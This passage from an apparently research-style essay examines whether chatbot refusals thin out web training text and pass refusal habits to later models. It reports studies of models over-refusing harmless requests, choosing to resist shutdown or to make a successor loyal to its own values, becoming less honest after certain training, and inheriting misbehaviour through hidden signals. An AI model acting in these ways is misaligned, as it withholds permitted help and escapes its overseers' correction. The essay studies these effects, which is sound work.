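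Gaps left by refusals could be harder to fill with translated text than gaps left by state censorship. China's censors have much less control over what people publish in English, whereas a chatbot that declines to explain something in one language may decline in others too. However, the loss in any one language would probably be far smaller than under state censorship.

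## Do successors pick up the habit of refusing or avoiding?

A successor could learn to refuse from published refusals, which are examples of the behaviour in its training corpus. Where a refusal stopped someone from writing an answer, the successor could pick up the habit only from the text around the gap.

If 100 web pages contain a request for the firing values of a pyrotechnic charge, with an answer on 90 and a refusal on 10, a model that reproduced these proportions would refuse 10% of the time. If earlier models' refusals keep 60 of the answers off the web, 30 answers and 10 refusals remain, and the rate rises to 25%. If the 60 people who were refused also post those refusals, there are 30 answers and 70 refusals, and the rate is 70%.

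Missing answers can therefore amplify a habit of refusing that is already in the training text, though less than published refusals can. They cannot create the habit this way, because removing answers from text that contains no refusals leaves the refusal rate at zero. But models also generalise from similar requests, so a successor trained on no text about firing circuits might still decline a request about them because people usually decline requests about explosives.

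### Why base models refuse

In the 2024 test in *Base LLMs refuse too*, the three base models refused 48% of harmful requests but only 3% of harmless ones, so they were responding to the harm and not declining at random. Their post-trained versions refused 90% of harmful requests. The main explanations for the base models' refusals are leaked chatbot text, filtered or model-written training data, and refusals by ordinary people.

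LLaMA 1's refusals showed that leaked text cannot explain all of the refusals. A comment under the post adds a second case, Pythia-12B, which was trained on the Pile, a public corpus that also predates ChatGPT. It refused 13% of the requests, although many of its other answers were nonsense. When the prompt first described a chat with a polite AI assistant, the model refused all of them, often by saying it did not understand or could not help.

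Another commenter suggested that filtering was responsible. The developers of Gemma 2, one of the three models, had removed unsafe text from its corpus, and the loss of harmful answers might have made refusals the most likely continuation. This is a version of the gap hypothesis. The commenter later backed away from this explanation because LLaMA 1 also refuses, but still thought that filtering and leaked text could explain why newer base models refuse more fluently.

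Ordinary human refusals are the explanation that best fits the older models. In most texts, an assistant asked to help with a crime would say no, so a base model predicts the same. A commenter guessed that a "henchman" would be less scrupulous. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers some support for this explanation from newer models. It identified the internal pattern that marks the assistant character in two finished models, then strengthened that pattern in their base versions while those models completed descriptions of themselves. The descriptions shifted towards helpful human roles. The paper concludes that the assistant character comes mainly from helpful, harmless human characters that the base model already knew. However, this experiment did not count refusals.

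### A test on public training text

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) tested the leak explanation on chatbots' denials of having an inner life, typically phrases like "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings". The test used two small models with public training data, a smaller Pythia and OLMo 2. OLMo 2 was trained on newer text that includes chatbot transcripts, which Šekrst approximated with the public corpus Dolma. Šekrst expected OLMo 2 to pick up such phrases from leaked transcripts during pretraining.

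The model Šekrst tested did not pick up the habit of denying feelings during pretraining. Šekrst prompted it with "As an AI language model, I don't have" at 24 points over four trillion tokens of pretraining, and the probability of "feelings" as the next word stayed near zero, ending at 0.1%. After post-training on sample dialogues, it was 25%. The phrase "as an AI language model" never appears in the Pile's 383 billion tokens. It appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma and 2,664 times per billion in the post-training dialogues.

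Multiplying these rates by the size of each collection gives about 730 copies in Dolma and 1,700 in the dialogues. The dialogues had only a little more than twice as many copies, but they were 4,000 times smaller than Dolma, and the copies appeared in the assistant's own turns. How concentrated a phrase is and who speaks it seem to matter more than its total count. The base model could already write a chatbot's lines, since 74% of the passages in which it called itself an AI followed prompts that were stories about one.

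The wording and the answer also changed separately. OLMo 2 denied having an inner life in 41% of its answers to direct questions before post-training and in 44% after training on sample dialogues. The figure rose to about 60% only after a later stage that trained it towards preferred answers.

If refusals work the same way, a few stray ones in a web corpus would not teach a successor to refuse like a chatbot. Instruction data in the corpus is a more likely source. According to Qwen2's technical report, its developers mixed such data into pretraining, as they had for earlier Qwen models. The Qwen model in the 2024 test refused much as a chatbot would.

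However, denying an inner life is different from refusing a harmful request. The largest of these models also had 1.4 billion parameters, and a corpus collected in 2026 would probably contain many more chatbot phrases than Dolma does.

### Refusals added on purpose

*Safety Pretraining* tested a much larger dose of refusals. Its refusal dialogues, made from harmful web pages, often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names or roles such as student and teacher, so many of them read like one person refusing another.

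They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of text, then gave them the same kind of instruction and safety training. At that point the models complied with almost no harmful requests. A little further training on school mathematics problems weakened the refusals and exposed differences between the models. From the third row of the table below, each training mixture includes the text from the mixture in the row above.

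| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Plus harmful pages rewritten with context and warnings | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus articles explaining why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

The model refused less often when it was trained on only the safest pages, which left a gap where harmful text had been. The commenter on Gemma 2 had suggested the opposite. The researchers think a model that never sees harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. The difference is only five points, and it may reflect how well safety training lasts more than how a base model behaves before that training.

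The refusal dialogues lowered compliance by 8.5 points, so a model can learn to refuse from refusals in its pretraining text. The researchers added the dialogues to data that already included the rewritten pages, so the size of the effect might be different without those pages.

A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), varied when this kind of material entered the corpus. Adding it from the middle of pretraining produced the safest models when they generated text in the ordinary way. Adding it from the beginning worked best when generation also used a method that steers the model away from harmful continuations as it writes.

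Evidence is mixed on whether the habit spreads to harmless requests. *Safety Pretraining* reports no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful, but *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) found that the same project's released model tended to over-refuse. It refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, which it called inappropriate, and declined to design a nappy advertisement because it would not help with anything about children's products. A successor that learned from published refusals might likewise start refusing requests that no earlier model had refused.

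### Removing and adding text about AI

The fullest comparison of missing and added text looks at whether models behave badly, rather than whether they refuse or avoid topics. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model behaves worse because its corpus contains so many accounts of AI systems behaving badly. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first used ordinary web text. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove discussion of AI and negative descriptions of other intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the main corpus, which they replaced by repeating other pages. The third and fourth used the ordinary text plus about 1% of model-written documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for the third model and well for the fourth.

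The team then asked each model 4,174 questions, addressing it as an AI assistant. Each question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the system's developers or users would want. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the assistant's own values. A model guessing at random would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the team held out the other 1,503.

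| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second row shows that a gap can change what a model tends to do as well as what it knows, even if the model doesn't detect the gap. The deleted pages presumably make a model more likely to predict that an AI system will deceive people or resist being shut down. Without them, the model's choices depended on the rest of the corpus. By the same reasoning, a shortage of answers about firing circuits would make a successor more inclined to refuse only if the remaining text already favoured refusing.

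Adding good examples had a larger effect than removing bad ones, and the effect carried over to the held-out questions. Doing both had about the same effect as adding good examples alone. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the added documents describe an AI system considering a harmful action and rejecting it. A model trained on the filtered text would have seen few examples of an AI system deciding whether to take a harmful action.

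However, training on more text about a behaviour did not always produce more of it. The documents about misbehaving AI raised misaligned choices by only six points, and not at all on the held-out questions. After post-training, the model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that post-training may correct a behaviour more easily when the model has seen more of it. If so, a corpus full of refusals might make the habit of refusing easier to train away, though nobody seems to have tested this.

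The benefit of the good examples lasted through post-training. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the covered questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good examples, when both were given a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour.

Adding the good examples only in a short final stage of training worked nearly as well as adding about ten times as many throughout. After post-training, the models made misaligned choices 15.2% and 13.2% of the time, respectively. Developers often put their most carefully chosen text, some of it model-written, near the end of training, so refusals in that text could have more influence than the same number scattered across a web crawl.

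These results come from one training run per condition and from two-option questions, which don't test how a model would act in a long task. The models are also much smaller than commercial ones. But the team changed only the text about AI, so the comparison isolates that text's effect far better than a comparison of commercial models could.

### Can a gap create the habit by itself?

No published experiment appears to show a model learning to refuse or avoid a subject from missing text alone. In *Alignment Pretraining* the gap weakened an existing tendency, and in *Safety Pretraining* it made models refuse less. EleutherAI's filtered models also showed no sign of reluctance, since they answered well once the prompt supplied the information.

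A successor could pick up avoidance more easily than refusal because avoidance, unlike refusal, leaves text behind. A page that describes a protest but omits the shootings shows how to write about the protest without mentioning them. A model could learn that pattern even if other pages had taught it about the shootings. ChatGPT's answer about the Uyghurs in Simplified Chinese looks like this. The cause in that case would be the pages that omit facts, along with any official text. Missing pages would contribute only by making those pages a larger share of the total.

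An experiment could separate these possibilities by using invented subjects, which no other text mentions. Researchers would write questions and answers about each subject and train identical models on four versions:

- the questions with full answers;
- the questions with the answers deleted;
- the questions with refusals in place of the answers;
- the questions with answers that always omit the same detail.

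Researchers would then ask each model about the subjects, with the facts included in the prompt. A model that had learned a habit of refusing or avoiding would still decline or omit the detail. If the second model declined, that would be the first evidence that a model can pick up this habit from the gaps earlier models left.

### What else a refusal might teach

A refusal such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is also a first-person statement of inability. Results from Wu, Li and colleagues (October 2026) suggest that training on such statements can affect more than the situations they describe. For *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, they trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each set of about 343 reactions expressed one of six beliefs about the self, such as that the speaker is incapable, but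 almost never stated it outright. The researchers use "belief" to mean a consistent pattern of responses and make no claim about experience.

They then gave the models other kinds of situations, such as explaining why something had happened, each with six possible replies. The share of replies that matched the trained belief rose from 16.7%, the rate expected by chance, to between 31% and 41%. For three of the models, the researchers also compared versions trained as "incapable" with versions trained as "capable". On factual questions that both could answer correctly, the incapable versions chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. Without that option, the two did about equally well. The incapable versions were also quicker to give up after being told that an answer was wrong.

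This disposition to avoid answering involved no loss of knowledge, and it came from text that contained no factual questions. Refusals of harmful requests stayed at 94% to 100% whatever the belief. Published refusals might therefore make a successor less willing to answer in general without making it more careful about harm. That is only a guess, because Wu and colleagues did not train on refusals.

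The reactions also had a weaker effect when they were not the model's own replies. In one model, the average shift was 22.0 points for its own replies, 16.5 when the text reported them as another person's thoughts, and 11.2 when they were examples on a worksheet. Most refusals on the web are quoted or transcribed from screenshots, which is closer to the weaker conditions. Mixing in reactions that expressed another belief also weakened the effect, and a web corpus is far more varied than any mixture in this study.

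### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Removing every published refusal would not be enough to keep a successor from learning to refuse if it can inherit traits from unrelated text. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) calls this subliminal learning. In the main experiments, a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, generates only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers then starts to favour owls too. The effect also occurred with a general tendency to misbehave.

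In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how well such a trait survives. They trained three teachers, all copies of a Qwen model, to prefer owls, then trained students on only those teacher outputs that consisted of digits and punctuation. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The first students did so in 55.6% of answers, and an untrained copy never did. After ten rounds, each with a fresh student, the rate was 21.1%.

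The last students stopped mentioning owls when the researchers removed the model's default opening instructions, but a measure of their internal activity still showed the trait on every question. A test that counts refusals under only one set of instructions could miss an inherited habit in the same way.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colour preferences, among other traits, and found that students can pick up traits similar to the teacher's as well as the teacher's own. A tester who looked only for the teacher's own refusals could overlook a related form of caution.

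The number experiments are a poor model of what happens on the web, mainly because the student normally has to start from the same base model as the teacher, or from one that behaves very similarly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a reason for this. It describes a trait as a direction in a model's internal activity and tests whether adding that direction helps another model predict the teacher's text. It helped between two OLMo models from the same family, although less for number sequences than for ordinary text, but did not help in the same way between models from different families. A successor pretrained from scratch is a new base model, even if the same company built the earlier one.

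The type of training matters too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation, which saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. According to Vo and colleagues, the effect disappeared in that paper's experiments when the researchers trained all the weights, as pretraining does. Another team also found the effect reliably only with low-rank adaptation, but considers this a clue to how the effect works, not an artefact. OpenAI's models also show the effect, but the company does not reveal how its fine-tuning service works. Nature Asia notes that favourite animals and trees are simple traits, and more complex ones may not transfer as easily.

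Subliminal learning from numbers is therefore more plausible when a company fine-tunes a model on text from another version of that model than when someone else pretrains a model on that text after crawling it from the web.

Traits seem to pass between model families more easily through ordinary language. Vo and colleagues cite an experiment in which it carried a trait between models with different designs. In November 2026, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues reported in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* 6,575 small datasets that look like normal post-training data but change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, for example by making it resist being shut down. They designed the datasets using a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and many also worked on larger models and other families. Machine-learning researchers who read samples could predict the side effect only 63%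 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Ye and colleagues searched for these datasets deliberately, so the number they found is weak evidence of how often such effects arise by accident. They do cite an accidental case, in which a set of business-skills examples that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 turned out to make the model less honest. Hedged and evasive answers are also ordinary language, so a successor may pick up a cautious manner from them even if it doesn't share a base model with the earlier model, and even on subjects that no earlier model refused to discuss.

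## Do the gaps grow from one generation of models to the next?

A successor trained on a corpus with gaps will write text that later models train on. If it writes less about a subject because its corpus contained less about that subject, and also refuses some requests about it, the subject could become rarer with each generation. Researchers have mostly studied a related process, in which models trained on other models' output lose rare content without refusing anything.

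### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. At first, rare content disappears. Later, the models' output barely varies and has little in common with the original data. The main cause is sampling. If a fact appears on one page in a million and a model writes only 500,000 pages, the fact will probably not appear on any of them, in which case a successor trained only on those pages cannot learn it. Imperfect training methods and limits on what a model can represent add errors.

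To test this, Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new copy on text written by the previous one. When asked to continue a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation began listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The models also got worse at predicting real articles, but only slightly when each generation's training data included 10% of the original text. The paper's proofs assume that no original text remains, as its 2025 *Author Correction* makes clear.

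That assumption is unrealistic, because publishing new pages doesn't delete the old ones. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short stories and had each model write a new collection as large as the original. Each generation predicted real test stories less well than the last when the new stories replaced the old ones, but as well or better when the new stories were added to the old ones.

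They also analysed a simple statistical model. With replacement, its error after *n* generations is proportional to *n*. With accumulation, it is proportional to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The *i*th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the accumulated data, so its random errors add only 1/*i*² to the squared error.

Later work supports this result but finds limits to it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, accumulation prevents collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. It also constructs artificial cases that break those assumptions, in which collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) calculate that even in a simple model with replacement, the time to total collapse grows with the amount of data. With a corpus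 as large as the public web, total collapse would take trillions of generations. They still expect future models to lose some rare content, but can't say how much or how quickly.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, used Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* to measure the loss of rare words in very simple models, which predict each word mainly from the two before it. When models wrote all of the new text, the training text contained 20% of its original rare words after 12 generations. That share was 49% when each generation included 10% fresh text from the book, and 86% with 50% fresh text. Keeping all the earlier text preserved every rare word.

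### Why more data does not cure a refusal

Accumulating more data makes random sampling errors proportionally smaller, but it does not reduce the share of texts lost to refusals. Suppose one text in 10,000 is about firing circuits. A sample of a million texts would contain about 100 of them, with a typical chance error of 10, or 10%. A sample of a billion would contain about 100,000, with a typical error of 0.3%. If models refuse 60% of requests for such texts, the loss is 60% in both samples. Random errors can also offset one another, because chance is as likely to make a subject more common as less common, whereas refusals always make it rarer.

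Curated training loops, in which someone selects which of a model's outputs the next model trains on, are therefore a closer comparison. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues studied image generators that offer users several pictures to choose from. If each new model trains only on the chosen pictures, the more appealing kinds become more common and the least appealing gradually disappear, even if every model learns perfectly from unlimited data. Mixing in real pictures each time limits how far the models drift, but they still shift towards what users prefer.

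A refusal selects text in a similar way, except that a developer's policy determines what is left out. Ferbach and colleagues' equation for mixed data multiplies the chance of producing each picture by a factor that depends on the picture's appeal. For a refused subject, the corresponding factor is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the refusal rate.

Selecting which samples to keep can also undo the protection that comes from accumulating data. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) added new data to the old in every generation, but kept only the generated samples closest to a chosen target. Variety then shrank towards zero following a power law, quickly at first and more slowly later. Their proof assumes that the data follow a bell curve, and their selection is harsher than a refusal policy, which doesn't affect most subjects.

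Selecting which generated text to train on can help when the selection tests for something the model might otherwise lose. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two seven-billion-parameter models on their own text for ten generations and measured how consistently similar sentence structures expressed similar meanings. Without selection, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping a random 70% of passages did not prevent the fall, but keeping the 70% that worked best for tasks such as answering questions did. A refusal policy excludes subjects without any such test of usefulness.

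### A recursion for one subject

Let *s*(*t*) be how often a subject appears in the corpus of generation *t*, relative to how often it would appear without refusals, so *s*(0) = 1. People write a share 1 − *a* of new text and cover the subject at the original rate. Models write the rest. Suppose they would cover the subject as often as their own training text did, but refuse a share *r* of the time. If each corpus contains only the newest text, and text on other subjects fills the space, then

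*s*(*t*+1) = (1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *r*)*s*(*t*)

The first step gives 1 − *ar*, the one-generation formula used earlier. The subject stops becoming rarer when *s*(*t*+1) equals *s*(*t*), which happens at

*s*\* = (1 − *a*) / (1 − *a*(1 − *r*))

With *a* = 0.35 and *r* = 0.6, the subject falls to 79% of its original frequency after one generation and settles at about 76%. Most of the drop happens in the first generation because people keep supplying most of the text. With *a* = 0.9, it falls to 46%, then 27%, and settles at about 16%. With *a* = 1, models supply all the text, so the subject's frequency falls to 40% of its previous value each generation and approaches zero.

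Rare refusals can also add up over generations if models write nearly all of the text. At a refusal rate of 3.3%, the loss grows from 1.2% to 1.7% if models write 35% of the text (*a* = 0.35), but from 3% to 23% if they write 90% (*a* = 0.9).

Le uses an equation of the same form to track whether each fact appears in a corpus at all, not how often. An earlier version of Le's paper assumed that 10% fresh text would supply 10% of the rare words. In the Darwin experiment, the fresh text supplied 15%, because a word that appears several times survives if even one of its appearances does. A subject that falls to 76% of its original frequency may therefore lose far fewer than 24% of its facts.

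The weakest assumption in the recursion is that models write about a subject as often as their training text did, because users choose most of the subjects. If users keep asking about firing circuits at the original rate, and each model still knows enough to answer, the subject stays at 1 − *ar* of its original share in every generation (79% with *a* = 0.35 and 46% with *a* = 0.9), and the gap doesn't grow after the first generation.

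The recursion fits details that users don't know to ask for better, such as an eyewitness report of a protest. With the earlier rates of 3.3% for refusals and 9% for omissions, and *a* = 0.35, such a detail would settle at 94%, just below the 96% calculated for one generation. With *a* = 0.9, it would fall to 89% after one generation and eventually settle at 48%. A detail that becomes this rare may disappear by chance, as in ordinary model collapse.

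### Older text, fewer human writers and new policies

Developers can slow the decline by keeping older text, but the effect depends on how much they keep. The table shows the subject's relative frequency in the corpus after ten generations, with *r* = 0.6.

| Text in each corpus | *a* = 0.35 | *a* = 0.9 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the newest text | 76% | 16% | 0.01% |
| All text so far, in batches of equal size | 79% | 36% | 26% |
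| Three quarters from before chatbots, one quarter new | 95% | 85% | 83% |

In the second row, the original text makes up a shrinking share of the corpus, so the subject's frequency approaches the same limits as in the first row, but much more slowly. With *a* = 1, the frequency falls roughly in proportion to *t*^(−*r*), a power law like the one Qiao and colleagues found for variety. In the third row, the original text never falls below three quarters of the corpus, so the subject survives even if models write all the new text.

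Keeping that share constant gets harder as corpora grow. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. If the corpus doubled in every generation and all the added text was new, half of each corpus would be new. With *a* = 1, the subject would then fall to about 3% after ten generations, not the 26% in the table. Actual losses would be smaller because some of the text added to real corpora comes from old pages that earlier developers hadn't used.

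When people write less, *a* rises. If they write half as much while models write the same amount, *a* rises from 0.35 to about 0.52 and the subject settles at 61% instead of 76%. This assumes people cut back equally on every subject, which may be wrong if they turn to public forums when a chatbot refuses.

Le's model of human behaviour suggests another reason why people might keep writing about refused subjects. In the model, people either ask a chatbot for a fact or find it out themselves, and they shift towards the better option until the two are equally good. If finding out costs 30% of what the fact is worth, the chatbot is right 70% of the time at that point. A chatbot that refuses is less useful, so by the same logic more people would research refused subjects themselves and write about what they found. Le checked the model only by simulation and did not include refusals.

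Refusal policies also change between generations, not always in the same direction. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that updated GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than earlier versions, while a newer Qwen model refused slightly more. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that the refusal rate on one test rose from 6.62% for Llama 2 to 8.61% for Llama 3.1, and that refusal behaviour varied less within model families than between them.

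If models stopped refusing altogether, the recursion would become

*s*(*t*+1) = (1 − *a*) + *a* *s*(*t*)

and the remaining gap would shrink to *a* times its previous size in each generation. With *a* = 0.35, a subject at 76% would recover to about 91% after one generation and 97% after two. With *a* = 0.9, the gap would take about seven generations to halve, although refusals had caused most of it in two. With *a* = 1, the subject would never recover, because models would go on reproducing the reduced frequency. Recovery would be faster if users kept asking about the subject or developers brought back older text.

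### How closely do real corpora match?

Real corpora contain text from many models with different policies. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) criticises earlier theory for treating collapse as a single chain in which each model learns only from the last. In the recursion, *r* can stand for the average refusal rate, weighted by how much each model would write on the subject. If half of that text would come from models that refuse 60% of the time and half from models that never refuse, *r* is 0.3. With *a* = 0.35, the subject then settles at 86%. A model that never refuses would still pass on part of the gap if it wrote less about the subject because its training text contained little about it.

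Averaging may be too simple if models also influence one another's output in other ways. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) cites research in which these interactions could strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect of human curation.

Filtering also changes the result, because favouring well-linked sites, which carry less AI text, lowers *a*. A developer raises *a* when it adds model-written text of its own. The recursion may also describe this added text more accurately, because no outside users are requesting the missing subjects.

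Filters can also remove rare content. In one of Le's tests with OPT-125m, keeping the half of each model's output that the model had rated most likely left 5% of the rare words after ten generations, while keeping a random half left 57%. A refused subject that had already become rare could therefore get even rarer if a developer chose text because it resembled what models usually write.

A filter's standard can also drift. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) used model-made labels to decide which gene measurements were worth keeping for a prediction task. Each generation of labels came from the previous model, and the selection moved away from the one that real labels would have produced. Later models could not use measurements that the filter had dropped, and more data alone could not correct a ranking that the labels had reversed. A developer that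 trains each new web filter on the previous model's judgements might have a similar problem with whole subjects, though choosing web pages is a very different task.

Successors could also inherit knowledge through their weights. Le trained models on statements about where 2,000 fictional people lived, with 30% fresh text in each generation. Models that continued from their predecessor's weights answered 65% of questions correctly, compared with 19% for models that restarted from the same original weights. But when 40% of the facts changed in each generation, the models with inherited weights gave outdated answers 21% of the time, compared with 8% for the models that restarted. As of early 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no leading model whose developer had trained it by continuing from its predecessor's weights, and a successor pretrained from scratch can learn only from its corpus.

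## How could the gaps be detected?

A corpus doesn't show which pages were never written. To tell whether 5,000 pages on firing circuits is too few, an analyst has to estimate how many there would have been without refusals. That estimate has to come from a reference outside the corpus, and each possible reference depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

| Reference | What the analyst has to assume | A typical false alarm |
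|---|---|---|
| Text from before late 2022 | People would have kept writing about the subject at the same rate | People lost interest in the subject or gave it a new name |
| Other languages | Interest changes in step across languages, and models refuse less in the other language | A product goes off sale in one country |
| Edited reference works and library catalogues | Editors choose subjects for reasons unrelated to refusals, and keep up to date | An entry survives for a subject people no longer write about |
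| Logs of requests and refusals | People who make a request would have published the answer | Users testing a model's limits send the same request thousands of times |
| Models with different policies | The models know the same things and receive the same requests | One model declines because it lacks the information |

### Earlier text and other languages

The best precedent for finding a gap this way is *Quantitative Analysis of Culture Using Millions of Digitized Books* (Michel, Shen and colleagues, 2011), which counted words in 5.2 million books. In German books, the full name of the Jewish artist Marc Chagall appeared once between 1936 and 1944 and nearly 100 times between 1946 and 1954. In English books, it kept getting more common.

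To search for other victims of Nazi censorship, they divided the frequency of each person's name in 1933–1945 by its average frequency in the years before and after. In German, 9.8% of people scored below one fifth, including Pablo Picasso at 0.12. In English, fewer than 1% scored below one fifth or above five. The English figures help rule out false alarms, since a person people had simply stopped discussing would probably have faded in both languages.

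Gaps left by refusals would be much harder to find. The German scores below one fifth mean falls of more than 80%, whereas the earlier estimates of lost text ranged from 1.2% to 21%, assuming models write 35% of new pages. Even Nazi blacklists sometimes had small effects. The typical blacklisted historian's name became only 9% less common, compared with 76% for philosophers. The index also uses text from after the censorship ended, which isn't yet available for refusals because models are still refusing.

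An analyst could combine the two references more simply. Suppose mentions of firing circuits fall from 100 to 60 per million pages in English after 2022, and from 100 to 75 in another language. If English had followed the other language, it would have 75 mentions per million pages, so a fifth of the expected mentions are unaccounted for. If models also refuse in the other language, the true loss is larger.

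Ordinary changes in what people write can look like gaps. "The Great War" became rarer in English books after 1941 because people switched to "World War I". Interest in events also fades, and mentions of "1973" had halved by 1983. A subject that was in the news in 2021 should therefore be rarer by 2026 even without refusals. A fairer test would be whether it faded faster than a similar subject from 2016 had faded by 2021.

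The mix of sources can change too. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), in *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus*, found that scientific texts made up a growing share of the same collection of books during the twentieth century. For example, capitalized "Figure", as in captions, became more common than "figure" in the 1960s. They also point out that the collection is like a library with one copy of each book, so its word counts are a poor measure of how widely people read or discussed a subject.

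Web crawls have a similar problem because sites increasingly block AI companies' crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 27 reputable news sites, but only one misinformation site, had switched from explicitly allowing an AI crawler to blocking it. According to Bouchaud, 9.5% of the websites examined block Common Crawl's crawler, and more sites blocked OpenAI's crawler after the company announced it in summer 2023. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) warned that such restrictions would leave corpora with less news, fewer forum posts and older pages. Coverage of a subject discussed mainly in newspapers could therefore seem to shrink soon after chatbots became popular, even if no model had ever refused to discuss it.

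One precaution is to count only sites that the crawler could collect in both periods. Another is to adjust for the mix of pages, as *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* did when comparing well-linked sites with obscure ones. It recalculated each group's AI share as if every group had the same mix of languages, page lengths and domain types, and no share changed by more than 1.2 percentage points. This adjustment can only cover features the analyst has recorded.

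Using related subjects as the reference is also risky, because they may all have become rarer together. *Guideline for improving the reliability of Google Ngram studies* shows that religious words in general became rarer in Russian books around the 1920s, under Soviet persecution, and stayed fairly flat until the 1990s. Anyone who compared one religious word with the others would have seen little sign of this decline.

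### Reference works

An encyclopedia or dictionary can serve as a checklist of subjects that ought to appear in a corpus. The checklist will be least complete for obscure subjects, where a small loss of text matters most. Michel and colleagues estimated that 52% of the English words used in books are in no standard dictionary. More than half of the words that the *American Heritage Dictionary* added in 2000 were already in use a century earlier. The same dictionary still listed 2,220 obsolete words, such as "diestock", whose rarity in a modern corpus would falsely suggest a gap.

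A library catalogue could show whether publishers kept covering a subject while web pages about it became scarcer. But books usually take longer to produce than web pages, and their authors may be using the same chatbots.

### Logs and comparisons between models

A developer's log can help detect gaps because it records attempts as well as results. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) gives a small example. To train a model to refuse certain harmful prompts, the researchers generated a sample refusal for each prompt on a list. Some attempts failed, but keeping the full list made it possible to identify the prompts with no usable example, which the paper calls the "drop set". A request log could similarly identify requests with no usable answer, though it would show only where a gap might form.

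Comparing models' refusals can show which models might be responsible for a gap. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) gave three small models, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Mistral, two sets of prompts about people described as American or North Korean, many of them with a mental illness. Llama produced all 154 confirmed refusals among the 720 responses. It refused prompts about North Koreans 2.15 times as often as prompts about Americans in the first set and 1.76 times as often in the second. Text written with Llama could therefore have a gap that text written with the other two does not. The comparison would reveal nothing if every popular model refused the same subject.

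These comparisons require a list of subjects to check. Rager and colleagues introduced refusal discovery, which aims to find all the subjects a model refuses to discuss, without access to its training data. They tested an automated crawler on Tulu 3, a model whose developers had published its safety-training data. They report in their abstract that the crawler found 31 of 36 known refused topics within 1,000 prompts, although the results table adds up to 30. Asking the model directly found 28 and took fewer prompts.

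The crawler was more useful on DeepSeek-R1, where it found politically sensitive Chinese subjects that did not come up when the model was simply asked. It also found refusals on such subjects in a compressed version of a DeepSeek model that the company Perplexity had retrained to remove censorship. Perplexity's own fixed set of test questions had not revealed these refusals. The method cannot identify why a model refuses, and it finds only subjects that the model can put into words. It does not look for answers that leave something out without any indication.

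A list of refused subjects would allow a more specific test of the web. If refusals cause gaps, subjects that popular models refuse should have become rarer relative to similar subjects they answer, and the decline should have started after the refusals began. GPT-4.1's sudden increase in refusals about Israel provides one date to test. A decline caused only by fading public interest would not be expected to follow that timing, although news events could still affect both the refusals and how much people write about the subject.

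### Little's test

Statisticians often check whether gaps are missing completely at random (MCAR) with a test that Roderick Little published in 1988. *Testing MCAR via covariances* (2025) describes it as still the most widely used. Li (2013), in *Little's test of missing completely at random*, explains how it works. The analyst groups records by which fields are missing, then compares each group's averages with the estimated averages for all records. If the data are MCAR, the groups should differ only by chance. The test statistic is

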